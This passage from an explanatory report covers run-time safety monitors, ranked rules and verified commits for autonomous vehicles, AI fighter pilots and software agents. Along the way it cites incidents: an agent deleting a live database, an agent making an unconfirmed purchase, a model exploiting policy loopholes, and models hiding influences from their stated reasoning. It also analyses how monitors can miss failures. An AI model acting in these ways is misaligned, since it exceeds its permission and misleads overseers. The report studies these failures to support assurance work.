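| 3. Do not block the road for more than a minute | 9 minutes too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Do not cross a solid line | 0 | 0 | 15 metres | 15 metres |
| 5. Do not delay the passenger | 10 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 minutes |

The first rule eliminates crossing the line now, the second eliminates driving on the pavement, and the third eliminates waiting behind the lorry. So the car lets the cyclist pass and then crosses the line. If the lorry were going to move within 30 seconds, waiting would break neither the rule against blocking the road nor the rule against crossing the line, so the car would stay behind the lorry.

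If the designers swapped the third and fourth rules, the car would wait for the full 10 minutes, or even for 10 hours, because in a strict ranking no amount of harm under a lower rule can outweigh even a small violation of a higher one. A company should not decide alone whether keeping a street open for ambulances matters more than obeying a painted line, because that is a decision about public roads.

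A ranking also differs from the hard constraints of control improvisation when every option violates the top rule. Hard constraints then rule out every option, while the car can use a ranking to choose the one that violates the rule least. This is useful in an emergency, when even doing nothing has consequences. But a high rank alone does not guarantee that the car will obey a rule.

Ranking rules also cannot correct a mistake about where people are. If Cruise had ranked "never drive over a person" far above "clear the lane after a collision", the robotaxi would still have pulled over, because its software had placed the woman beside the car. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car should not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath it. If that rule had ranked above clearing the lane, losing track of the woman would have been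 a reason to stay still.

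## AI pilots in the X-62A fighter, and safety monitors that can take over

Designers can write traffic rules into a robotaxi's software, but a program that learns by trial and error may break a rule that its training leaves out. In August 2020, such a program flew a simulated F-16 fighter against an experienced US Air Force pilot and won all five fights. The attack it used most was one that the Air Force forbids its pilots to make in training.

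The match ended the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), DARPA wanted to show pilots that AI could learn the basic manoeuvres of a dogfight, or close-range air battle. Eight teams entered, and Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, won.

### A new tactic or a broken rule

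Heron's program turned straight towards its opponent, fired its gun and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision. The program scored 213 kills against the other programs and lost 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. The human pilot, whose call sign was Banger, never fired a shot. In the fifth fight he survived the first few passes with aggressive evasive manoeuvres but still lost.

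The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), the training rules in force at the time, generally required aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart in practice combat. Attackers also had to stop any gun attack within 9,000 feet if the aspect angle was more than 135 degrees. This angle is 0 degrees for an attacker directly behind the target and 180 degrees for one directly in front. On a real training flight, Heron's head-on attacks would have broken both rules.

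The 500-foot rule prevents accidents. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it is also useful in combat, because a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck an engine. In a simulator, a collision kills nobody. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator that modelled the aircraft's flight and damage, but it does not mention debris. If the simulator left debris out, the program could not have learned the combat reason for the rule.

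Within the contest, the head-on attack was therefore a new and effective tactic, and the program broke no rule by using it. Whether it served the goal of skill in real air combat depends on what the simulator left out. Developers could add debris to the simulator and retrain the program to see whether it still preferred the attack. An air force might accept the risk for a drone fighting an enemy but not for one practising against the air force's own pilots.

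The program had other advantages that a real aircraft would lack. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the AI pilots had "perfect state information", so they always knew exactly where the opponent was. A real aircraft has to estimate this from its sensors. A DARPA commentator quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) credited Heron's program with "superhuman aiming ability" but limited his praise to this scenario.

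Developers could try to teach the 500-foot rule by deducting points for breaking it. DeMay and colleagues, who built practice opponents for the contest, warn that extra rewards based on expert knowledge often encourage unintended behaviour. A penalty can also be too small. Suppose a win earns 100 points and flying too close loses 10. A program that maximises its average score will fly too close whenever doing so raises its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

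### The X-62A flights

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to try out different flight controls. In early December 2022, developers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme loaded their AI software into it and made several flights over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Engineers rewrote software overnight and flew it the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

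In September 2023 the AI flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and finally to nose-to-nose encounters. The two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph. If 1,200 mph was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision. The distance between them was still four times the minimum set by the training rules.

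The Defense Department said it had no formal method for verifying such software, so the team trained and tested the AI for compliance with safety and ethical requirements. The requirements listed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) included avoiding the ground and other aircraft, obeying combat training rules and having a clear line of fire. A Test Pilot School colonel quoted by The Debrief said there were no violations of the training rules. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), the edition then in force, kept both the 500-foot minimum and the limit on frontal gun attacks. If the colonel was right, the AI flew these fights without the frontal gun attacks that Heron favoured.

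Officials did not reveal who won. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, cited classification, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. He told Defense News, in *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), that the purpose was to show that such tests could be safe. But in December 2023, Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, had said of DARPA's work on crewed and uncrewed fighters that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test".

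Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off. Kohler reports that they never used the switch during the dogfights, and Defense News that they never had to take over. This is encouraging but limited evidence. If an AI needed rescuing on one flight in ten, its pilots would still have about an 11% chance of 21 flights without a rescue (0.9²¹). The software also kept changing, so the flights did not test a single version 21 times. (Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, which would make the total higher.)

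The Air Current reports that, besides the pilots, the X-62A has a system of automatic "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range. The Air Force left this core system unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run AI. The pilots never used their switch, but that does not show how often the automatic trips had to act.

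The trips also made the rapid changes possible. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update an AI pilot and fly it again within hours without airworthiness or safety problems. The engineers did not have to prove each new version safe, because the part they relied on for safety stayed the same.

### From one test aircraft to a fleet

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what had not been tested on the X-62A, including real-world sensors, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat. The tests have since widened to include a project in which an AI pilot practised evading missiles, reported in The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Test Pilot School students also gave feedback on software that measures how closely an AI pilot's behaviour in the air matches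 its behaviour in simulation.

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit that leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged. The pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use a group of these aircraft to test several AI pilots at once, including in combat beyond visual range. The programme's outgoing manager, Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it.

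The Air Force ultimately wants drones with no pilot on board, and even a pilot in the cockpit may react too slowly. Kendall estimated that the best human pilots take a few tenths of a second to act. At a closing speed of 1,200 mph, two aircraft come about 530 feet closer in 0.3 seconds. That is more than the minimum separation, so an automatic monitor has to enforce the limit.

### How a safety monitor decides when to take over

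Run-time assurance is a way to use a controller that nobody has proved safe. DARPA has also pursued this kind of continual checking for systems with learned parts in a programme named Assured Autonomy. The monitor repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts what would happen if the system took this action and then handed over to a trusted backup controller.
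3. If the backup could still keep the system within its limits, the monitor allows the action.
4. If not, the monitor gives control to the backup, which is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

Control can return to the first controller once the danger has passed.

The monitor has to act before the system reaches a limit. A car heading for a wall one metre away at 20 m/s (72 km/h) has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. Engineers therefore define a smaller set of recoverable states, which are the combinations of position, speed and direction from which the backup can keep the system within its limits from then on. A better backup makes this set larger.

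*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) checks this by computing the path the backup would fly. The path must stay within the limits and end in a set of states where the backup can keep the aircraft safe. For a car, that could mean standing still, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its backup might fly a level circle inside its permitted area.

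Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a line that it must not cross. Its backup takes 0.5 seconds to start braking and then slows the car by 5 m/s every second. The car covers 10 metres at constant speed during the delay (20 × 0.5) and 40 metres while braking (20² / (2 × 5)), so the monitor must act at least 50 metres before the line. If it checks ten times a second, it needs another 2 metres, because the car can travel that far between checks.

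| Speed | Braking | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | The monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 5 m/s² | 15 m | 90 m | 105 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.5 m/s² (wet road) | 10 m | 80 m | 90 m |

The car's margin, h, is its distance from the line minus the distance it needs to stop. A state is recoverable when h is zero or more. A monitor that waits until h reaches zero has to brake hard. A control barrier function allows a gentler response by limiting how fast the margin can shrink:

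dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The condition limits how fast the margin can shrink. The limit tightens as the margin gets smaller, and at zero the margin cannot shrink at all. If h starts at zero or above and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative.

With α set to 1 per second, the car at a steady 20 m/s loses 20 metres of margin every second, so it needs a margin of at least 20 metres. The monitor therefore starts to slow the car 70 metres from the line instead of 50. If the car were still doing 20 m/s at 60 metres, the condition would require braking of at least 2.2 m/s², less than half of what the brakes can do.

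*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of this method on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. The system smoothly blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the safety limits. A human flew the aircraft in these tests. The 2024 work on collision avoidance used a neural network trained by trial and error, but in a simulation of the X-62A. The results support the method, but neither set of tests put an AI pilot under this kind of monitor in a real aircraft.

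### What a monitor leaves unguarded

A monitor of this kind does not require repeatable behaviour. An AI pilot can fly a different path in every fight, and its developers can replace it overnight, as long as the aircraft stays in the recoverable set. Control improvisation builds limits into the program that makes the choices, whereas run-time assurance can impose them on a program that somebody else has already built. This makes run-time assurance useful for systems too complex to verify beforehand. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, report that some researchers consider the proof needed at the design stage intractable and want checks during operation instead.

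But the monitor guards only against hazards that somebody has written down. If its only rule had been that aircraft must not collide, it would have allowed Heron's program to pass within 100 feet of an opponent and fly through the debris. Chance and colleagues say it is still unresolved how to design a suitable "oracle", which decides whether observed behaviour is acceptable.

The guarantee also depends on the numbers in the calculation. If the road is slightly slippery and the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of the expected 5, the car will cross the line at about 9 m/s (32 km/h) even if the monitor works correctly and acts at 50 metres.

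It can be worse for a monitor to share the controller's sensors. The Cruise robotaxi's software wrongly located the woman beside the car, and a monitor that relied on the same location would have let the car pull over.

Suppose a controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 trips, and the monitor misses one such mistake in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous mistake gets past the monitor once in a million trips. But if they share a sensor that gives both of them wrong readings once in 10,000 trips, that fault alone causes 100 times as many failures. A better monitor would barely help if it used the same sensor, but giving the monitor its own sensor might.

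Engineers can make a monitor more cautious, but it will then intervene needlessly more often, and any needless intervention could lose a dogfight. A monitor that always assumes a wet road will stop a car 90 metres from the line when 50 would do. Even an accurate monitor may raise mostly false alarms if danger is rare. If one approach in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor wrongly intervenes in 1% of the safe ones, it will make about ten needless interventions for every necessary one.

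The backup's action also has to suit the circumstances. Stopping is a reasonable backup for one car, but it can cause problems when many robotaxis stop at once, as they did during the power cut in San Francisco.

Test planners can reduce these problems by restricting the context. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examined the hazards of a proposed flight test with two aircraft. The planners would prepare and simulate every flight in advance, and there would be no hostile aircraft. The system had to be safe only for "reasonable" movements of the aircraft in front. The planners also left extra space so that a safety pilot could recover if a test exceeded its limits. A combat aircraft would have few of these protections.

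### Checked changes in business software

A company can apply a similar idea to software agents by letting them work freely but checking the result before it takes effect. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) separates working state, which an agent may change as it likes, from authoritative state, the official record that the rest of the company relies on. The agent's work must pass a fixed check before it enters the official record. The company sets the conditions for this check before the agent starts, and the agent cannot alter them.

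In one example, a coding agent has to make a payment system reject invalid IBANs, the account numbers used for international transfers. To pass the check, the agent must meet seven conditions, including writing code that rejects invalid numbers with a particular error message, passing all the existing tests, using only approved outside software and leaving the acceptance tests unchanged.

Mandl and colleagues imagine three runs from the same starting point. The first agent writes the validation itself and passes. The second uses an outside library that is not on the approved list, so the check rejects its work even though the code may do what was asked. The third structures its code differently from the first but also passes. The company can accept the first or the third, because they are the same in every respect it chose to check.

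With this approach, the company doesn't need to make the language model's arithmetic repeatable. For each run, it keeps the starting state, the steps the agent took, the results of the checks and the accepted change. An auditor can then find out why a change entered the official record without reproducing the agent's text word for word.

The check has the same main weakness as a safety monitor. If nobody has decided whether the system should accept IBANs in lower case, one run may accept them, another may reject them, and both will pass. Claude Opus 4.5's ticket upgrade would also have passed a check based on the airline's written policy, because the policy did not rule it out.

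Checking at the end works only if the agent's earlier actions can wait or be undone. If Replit's agent had been working on a separate copy, a check could have rejected its deletion before it reached the live database. But a check after the purchase would not have helped the user whose agent bought eggs. Mandl and colleagues therefore place the check before any step with irreversible outside effects. They also recommend the approach mainly for work that is much easier to check than to produce. If checking is just as hard, the decision depends on human judgement and the agent is only an assistant.

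Mandl and colleagues argue from a worked example and do not measure how well the approach performs. They cite experiments by Dhage on agents that repeated regulated tasks. Several kinds of control had mixed effects on repeatability when used without a check on the agent's plan. When the software also checked the plan's format before the agent used any tools, most configurations became fully repeatable.

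## Tests for telling adaptive deviation from error

A fixed check can keep an agent's bad work out of a company's records, and a safety monitor can keep an aircraft within its limits. Neither shows whether an unplanned action inside the limits was a good idea. Somebody has to judge that afterwards, usually from a log and a result. The cases so far suggest six questions:

1. **Replay:** Does the behaviour recur when engineers run the system again with the same recorded inputs?
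2. **Changed situation:** Does the behaviour change sensibly when something relevant changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant details change?
3. **Hard constraints:** Did the system keep every limit that must always hold?
4. **Aimed purpose:** Did the action serve what people actually wanted?
5. **Authority:** Did the system have permission to take this action?
6. **Information:** Was the choice good on the information available at the time, or only lucky?

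Replay helps engineers investigate a run but does not measure its quality. A deviation is adaptive only if the answer to each of the other five questions is yes.

### Changing the situation

Testers of ordinary software compare a program's output with the correct one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that AI agents often have no single correct output, because several responses to a request can be acceptable. Among other methods, it recommends metamorphic testing, which checks whether the results of related runs compare as they should. The tester can do this without knowing the right answer for any of the runs. For example, changing a customer's name should not change a refund agent's decision, and a larger claim should not be more likely to succeed than a smaller one with the same evidence.

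The same method distinguishes two of the delivery robot's detours. If builders remove the scaffold, a robot that was responding to it will stay on the pavement, but the robot with water in its camera will still turn into the forecourt. If the builders only replace the scaffold's green netting with blue, both robots will still cross the forecourt. Changing the netting doesn't distinguish them, because a robot that ignores its surroundings also ignores irrelevant details. Testers therefore need to change both relevant and irrelevant details.

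When an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, a tester needs to run each version of a request many times. Anthropic suggested that empathy made Claude Opus 4.5 look for ways round the airline's rule. Suppose a tester checks this by giving an agent the same request 20 times with a story about a death in the family and 20 times without it. The agent uses the workaround 8 times with the story and 3 times without. If the story had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 8% of the time. With 100 runs of each version and the same proportions, that figure would fall below 0.01%.

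Even a clear difference in behaviour needs interpretation. A bereavement is irrelevant to whether a basic economy ticket allows changes, but a considerate airline might want its staff to look harder for a solution for a bereaved customer. Testers need some view of the system's purpose to decide which details are relevant.

Testers also have to decide which details of a scenario to change. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour* divides an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding, acting and infrastructure, and advises engineers to look for possible deviations in each. For the Cruise robotaxi, testers would try different positions of the woman's leg (sensing), a corrected map (infrastructure) and different rules for pulling over (deciding).

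### When a backup hides the cause

Engineers can also change an internal part of the system and rerun the incident. If the failure disappears, that part was a cause. If the failure remains, the part may still have contributed, as *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) shows with a simulated robot.

The robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away, and coming within 0.3 metres counts as a failure. One component detects the person and triggers braking. A second wrongly blocks the braking while a task is active. A third speeds the robot up whenever it falls below its target speed. In the original run, the robot never brakes and comes within 0.3 metres of the person after 1.7 seconds.

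Correcting the component that blocks the brakes does not prevent the failure. The robot slows down, but the component that maintains its speed then pushes against the brakes, so the robot settles at 0.5 metres per second and gets too close after 3.3 seconds. The robot stays clear only if the engineer corrects the blocking component and keeps the speed component switched off, as it was throughout the original run. The blocking component was therefore a cause, and the speed component was a backup that would have produced the failure if the blocking component had worked correctly.

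Ko grades causes by dividing 1 by the number of components an engineer must change or hold fixed to make the failure disappear. The blocking component gets 1/2, and a component with ten backups would get 1/11. A low grade means that one repair will not be enough. But holding components fixed can create combinations that never occur in practice, such as a slowed robot that makes no attempt to speed up, so the result becomes less convincing the more components the engineer holds fixed. The method also needs a simulator that reproduces the incident exactly, and Ko has not tried the method on a real robot.

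### The cases compared

The table applies the six questions to ten of the cases. "Unknown" means the published accounts discussed so far do not settle the question.

| Case | Recurs? | Changes sensibly? | Hard constraints kept? | Purpose served? | Authority? | Good on the information? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by KataGo's analysis | Adaptive |
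| AlphaGo's move 79 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No | Yes | No | Error |
| KataGo against the ring attack | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Error |
| Heron's head-on attack | Yes | Unknown | Contest rules, yes; Air Force rules, no | In the contest, yes | In the contest, yes | In the simulator, yes | Undecided outside the contest |
| The silent piano in *Climb!* | Unknown | Unknown | None at stake | Listeners may differ | Yes | Depends on how the pianist played the phrase | Undecided |
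| Claude Opus 4.5's ticket upgrade | Yes | Partly | Yes, as written | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Undecided |
| Operator's eggs | Occasionally | Unknown | No | No | No | No | Error |
| Replit's deleted database | Unknown | Unknown | No | No | No | No | Error |
| Cruise's pull-over | Likely, since every car had the defect | No | No | No | Only after a side impact | No | Error |
| Waymo and the school buses | Yes | Unknown | No | No | No | Unknown | Error |

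One case counts as adaptive, six count as errors and three are undecided. These numbers do not measure how common useful departures are, because people report failures and spectacular successes more often than ordinary detours. The verdict on move 37 is also provisional. The answer is yes to four of the five questions that matter, but the fifth is open because the published accounts do not show whether AlphaGo's choice would have changed sensibly with the position.

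Most of the errors were easy to identify. The four from deployed products each broke a limit or exceeded the system's permission, and a reviewer can often confirm this from a log without judging whether the action was clever. The Go errors broke no rules, so finding them required a stronger program or hundreds of games.

The undecided cases can't all be settled in the same way. For Heron's program, developers could add debris to the simulator and see whether the attack is still worthwhile. More tests would not settle the ticket upgrade, because the airline is fictional and nobody can say what its policy was meant to achieve. With *Climb!*, two listeners can agree on every fact about the performance and still disagree about whether the silence spoiled it.

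The questions also give the wrong answer for some emergency actions. If a delivery robot enters the road to avoid crushing a toddler against a wall, it breaks a hard constraint, so by definition the move is not an adaptive deviation, even though most people would approve of it. The remedy is to add the exception to the rule afterwards, because a constraint is no longer hard if the system may drop it whenever it has a good enough reason.

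### Worn-out motors and identical copies

Calling a departure an error leaves open what went wrong, a question Floridi and colleagues approach by comparing software with ordinary devices. A device dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type. A car's starter motor with missing teeth will sometimes fail to start the engine, and a cracked windscreen wiper leaves streaks. The standard is how other devices of the same type perform, so a cheap dart gun that often misses is working properly if other cheap dart guns miss as often.

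Floridi and colleagues say that a device misfunctions if it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect. Their example is a film camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer. They don't count exhaust fumes from a petrol car, because a car that burns petrol has to produce them, but they add that this judgement may change as cleaner cars become widely available at a similar cost.

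One could object that a camera's function is to take pictures without burning anybody, so an overheating camera fails at its function. The reply is that the list of harms to exclude would never end, since the camera must also not do things such as emit smoke or interfere with other appliances. The grocery company could not write down everything it wanted from its robot for the same reason.

Copies of a program do not wear out as starter motors do. If one motor fails and the rest work, something has happened to that motor. But every copy of a program contains the same instructions, so Floridi and colleagues attribute any difference in performance between copies to the hardware. If all the copies do badly, the design is wrong. For example, if a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes a program that adds them, every copy will add correctly, and the mistake is the programmer's.

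They apply this to a 2008 incident in which an update to the online game EVE Online included a file with the same name as one that computers needed to start up, and thousands of computers would not start. No copy of the update was defective compared with the others, since they all had the same conflict. A program as a type can therefore misfunction only by comparison with another possible program that does the same job without the side effect, and even then the cause is a design error.

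### Objections from both sides

Joe Dewhurst thinks philosophers should not speak of computers miscomputing. His *Mechanistic miscomputation* (2014) replies to an earlier paper by two of Floridi's co-authors, which counted a programmer's design errors as one kind of miscomputation. He holds that somebody else's mistake cannot make a machine miscompute if the machine works correctly as a physical mechanism. In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (2020), he concludes that there are only hardware problems and programming errors.

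De Haas and Houkes object to the claim that every failure without a hardware cause is a design error. They reject its two presuppositions, that engineers control a machine completely through their software and that the software is a self-contained unit. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and programs come between writing the software and running it. Its performance can therefore vary in undesirable ways even when no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error. In his summary of the paper, de Haas adds that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed or who could have anticipated it.

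Language models support this objection. Two servers can run identical copies of a model on working hardware and still give different answers to the same prompt, because they are handling different numbers of other requests. Floridi's side could reply that somebody chose arithmetic routines whose results depend on how many requests are processed together, so the variation is part of the design. But the model's developer, the programmers who wrote the serving software and the company that runs the server each made part of that choice, and each may have been unaware of the others' assumptions. The claim then holds only if "design" covers the work of several organisations.

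### Systems whose behaviour nobody wrote

The account is harder to apply to trained systems, in which no programmer wrote the instruction that produced the behaviour. Petricek (2017) discusses such a case in *Miscomputation in software*, using a dialogue between a teacher and invented pupils. In January 2016, Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian word for Russia into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. It had learned this from the way some Ukrainians wrote after Russia annexed Crimea.

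One pupil denies that this was an error, because the program followed its learning algorithm. Another replies that the specification can hardly have been to run that algorithm on whatever Ukrainians wrote online. The teacher suggests looking at how Google repaired the program. A third pupil reasons that if Google removed the offending text, the problem lay in the training data, which one could treat as an input to the program. If Google changed the algorithm, the error was in the program itself. A fourth finds it strange that what had gone wrong should depend on a later repair.

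The fourth pupil has a point, since the translation was equally bad whichever repair Google chose. It was an error because people wanted an accurate translation, and investigators can establish this before they know the cause.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) describes what a trained AI system is supposed to do in terms of its "deployment function", which is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot trained to predict the next word but deployed to answer factual questions has the function of answering them. A false answer is then a failure, even if it accurately predicts what people usually write.

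The paper extends the idea to parts of a neural network that nobody understands. Hurshman (2024) argues that such parts have no functions derived from anyone's intentions, because engineers have no beliefs about how they work. The paper responds with an analogy to Roman concrete. The Romans did not know that certain minerals made their concrete durable in seawater, but the minerals still served the Romans' purpose for the concrete. Similarly, a part of a network that normally helps a robotaxi recognise pedestrians would be malfunctioning if it stopped doing so.

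This saves the idea of malfunction for trained systems, but it ties the verdict to people's intentions, which can conflict. It also gives little guidance on how often a system has to succeed. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), many experts would readily call misclassification and nondeterminism features of machine learning, not bugs. Floridi's comparison with exhaust fumes is useful because it focuses on what people could have avoided. When the only way to get repeatable answers made a language model several times slower, one could defend the variation as necessary for a fast service. That defence gets weaker as methods appear that slow the model less.

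The claim that copies cannot differ also fits modern agents badly. If two copies of a refund agent store notes from their conversations, they may behave differently after a month, and one may do noticeably worse, much as a worn starter motor does worse than a new one of the same design. The notes affect what the agent does as directly as its instructions do, even though Floridi and his colleagues could treat them as data and not as part of the software.

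### Good decisions and good luck

Reviewers usually learn how an action turned out before they judge it, which can lead to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In an invented example, a careful robot scans each forecourt before crossing and hits someone once in 10,000 crossings. A careless robot takes cycle tracks without looking and hits someone once in 20 trips. One afternoon a child runs out from behind a gravestone into the careful robot, while the careless one meets nobody. A reviewer who looks only at that afternoon's results will approve of the careless robot.

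A company can reduce hindsight bias by showing reviewers the log only up to the moment of decision. It should also include ordinary trips, since reviewers who see only accidents will know how each trip ended.

The result is still evidence, but an accident is much stronger evidence than a success. Suppose a reviewer does not know which of the two robots made a trip and thinks both equally likely. A trip without an accident raises the probability that it was the careful robot only from 50% to 51%. An accident raises the probability that it was the careless one from 50% to 99.8%, which is a strong reason to investigate.

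Reviewers who judge a choice on the information available must also decide what counts as available. The Cruise robotaxi's software had recorded a side impact, for which pulling over was the planned response, but one of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs the whole time. Operator had no confirmation that its user wanted to buy the eggs, but it could have requested it. If reviewers count only what a system had already worked out, they will excuse every failure to check. A fairer standard also includes what the system's sensors had recorded and what it could easily have found out.

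The robotaxi's final stop shows the opposite problem. Stopping was the right action, but a mismatch between the wheels caused it, so the car was right only by luck. A reviewer who thought the car stopped to protect the woman would expect it to stop again in other accidents, including those without such a mismatch.

### Reasons that an agent gives

An agent's written reasoning may not show whether it was responding to the situation, because a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so the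 percentages may not apply to current ones.

Reviewers can test any reason an agent gives for its behaviour by changing the situation to remove the thing it mentioned, then seeing whether it still acts the same way. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, stopped using loopholes in an airline's policy when Anthropic closed them, which supports the reason it had given.

Huo and colleagues recommend basing tests on an agent's trajectory, the full record of its reasoning, responses, actions and observations. The recorded actions deserve more trust than the reasoning, because a company can check them against its database or bank account and has no similar way to check the reasoning. The Replit agent's confession, written after the event, is even weaker evidence.

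Reading a model's internal activity does not remove the difficulty of telling adaptive deviation from error. In Ko's simulation, the component that detects the person is active throughout. An investigator who found this activity would learn that the robot had detected the person, but not why it failed to brake.

### Disagreement about the purpose

Reviewers who agree on every fact may still disagree about what the system was for. For example, a passenger who upgrades a ticket to change its dates gets what he wants, but the airline loses a restriction it relied on. Averaging the reviewers' opinions would hide this conflict, so it is more useful to record whose purpose the action served, who lost by it and whether they had agreed to such losses.

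People also learn what they want by seeing what a system does. One of Petricek's pupils remarks that nobody would have thought to rule out "Mordor" before it appeared. But if reviewers may revise the purpose after every incident, a company can claim that it wanted any lucky result all along and that any bad one was a misuse. Reviewers can limit this by writing down how they would judge a few similar situations before they learn the result. For example, the airline's managers could decide whether an agent may cancel and rebook a ticket before they hear whether this customer was grateful. If the managers disagree, someone with authority over the policy must decide, because more evidence about the agent will not settle the question.

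### Why most approved departures may still be errors

Even a good reviewer will approve many errors if useful departures are rare. Suppose agents depart from their plans 1,000 times, and 50 of these departures are useful. A reviewer recognises 90% of the useful ones and wrongly approves 10% of the rest. The reviewer therefore approves 45 useful departures and 95 others, so only about 32% of the approved departures are useful.

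The company can improve this in two ways. Before the review, it can run automatic checks on hard constraints and permissions, which might remove 800 of the 950 bad departures and none of the useful ones. Or it can ask a second reviewer, equally good and fully independent of the first, to confirm each approval.

| Method | Useful departures approved | Others approved | Share of approvals that are useful |
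|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Automatic checks, then one reviewer | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Two independent reviewers | About 41 | About 10 | 81% |

The second reviewer helps this much only if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both read the same persuasive explanation from the agent, they may approve the same bad departures, and the share could stay close to 32%. A second reviewer who sees only the agent's actions, or who reruns the case under changed conditions, is more likely to catch what the first missed.

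A single reviewer would have to approve only about 0.5% of the bad departures, instead of 10%, for 90% of the approved departures to be useful. The reviewer's rejections are much more dependable, since only 5 of the 860 rejected departures are useful. If a wrong approval could lead to the loss of a database and a wrong rejection only delays some groceries, a company can accept losing those five useful departures. But if it later lets its agents learn from the approved departures, about two-thirds of the examples will be bad.

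## What assured autonomy requires before and after release

Reviewers can judge a departure only after it has happened, but a company must decide beforehand whether its system is safe enough to release. Autonomy is assured when people have understood and reduced its risks and argued with evidence that the remaining risks are acceptable, both before release and during use. Nobody can list everything such a system will do, so the argument also has to cover actions that nobody planned.

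### What the 2020 report asked for

*Assured Autonomy* came out of three workshops organised for the Computing Community Consortium, a group that helps set priorities for US computing research. It describes the subject as "understanding and mitigating risks of operating autonomous systems in our society". It warns that weak requirements put the public at risk now, while overly strict ones may stifle innovation.

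One of the report's main findings is that assurance depends on context and is never final. An argument that the delivery robot is safe assumes certain streets, weather and kinds of fault or attack. The report recommends stating these assumptions openly, along with what the argument does not guarantee and how easily a change in the surroundings could undermine it. Engineers used to design a system, verify it and deploy it. The report recommends that they verify it provisionally, then keep rechecking the assumptions and revising the design.

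The report also identifies a lack of usable requirements as a serious bottleneck. "The robot shall be considerate to pedestrians" is too vague to test. A tester could check "The robot shall pass a standing person at a distance of at least half a metre", but that covers only a small part of being considerate.

Engineers must also be able to trace a failure to its root cause, so the report recommends determinism, which it defines as performing the same action in a given state regardless of context. Under this definition, a robot can adapt only if its state includes everything it senses and remembers. The report adds that some circumstances may call for calculated risks to improve performance.

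Companies should not deploy a system widely without assurance, but some hazards appear only in use, so they cannot complete the assurance until the system is widely deployed. The report suggests that regulators could resolve this conflict by allowing calculated risks, but it does not specify how large those risks may be.

### An assurance case for one claim

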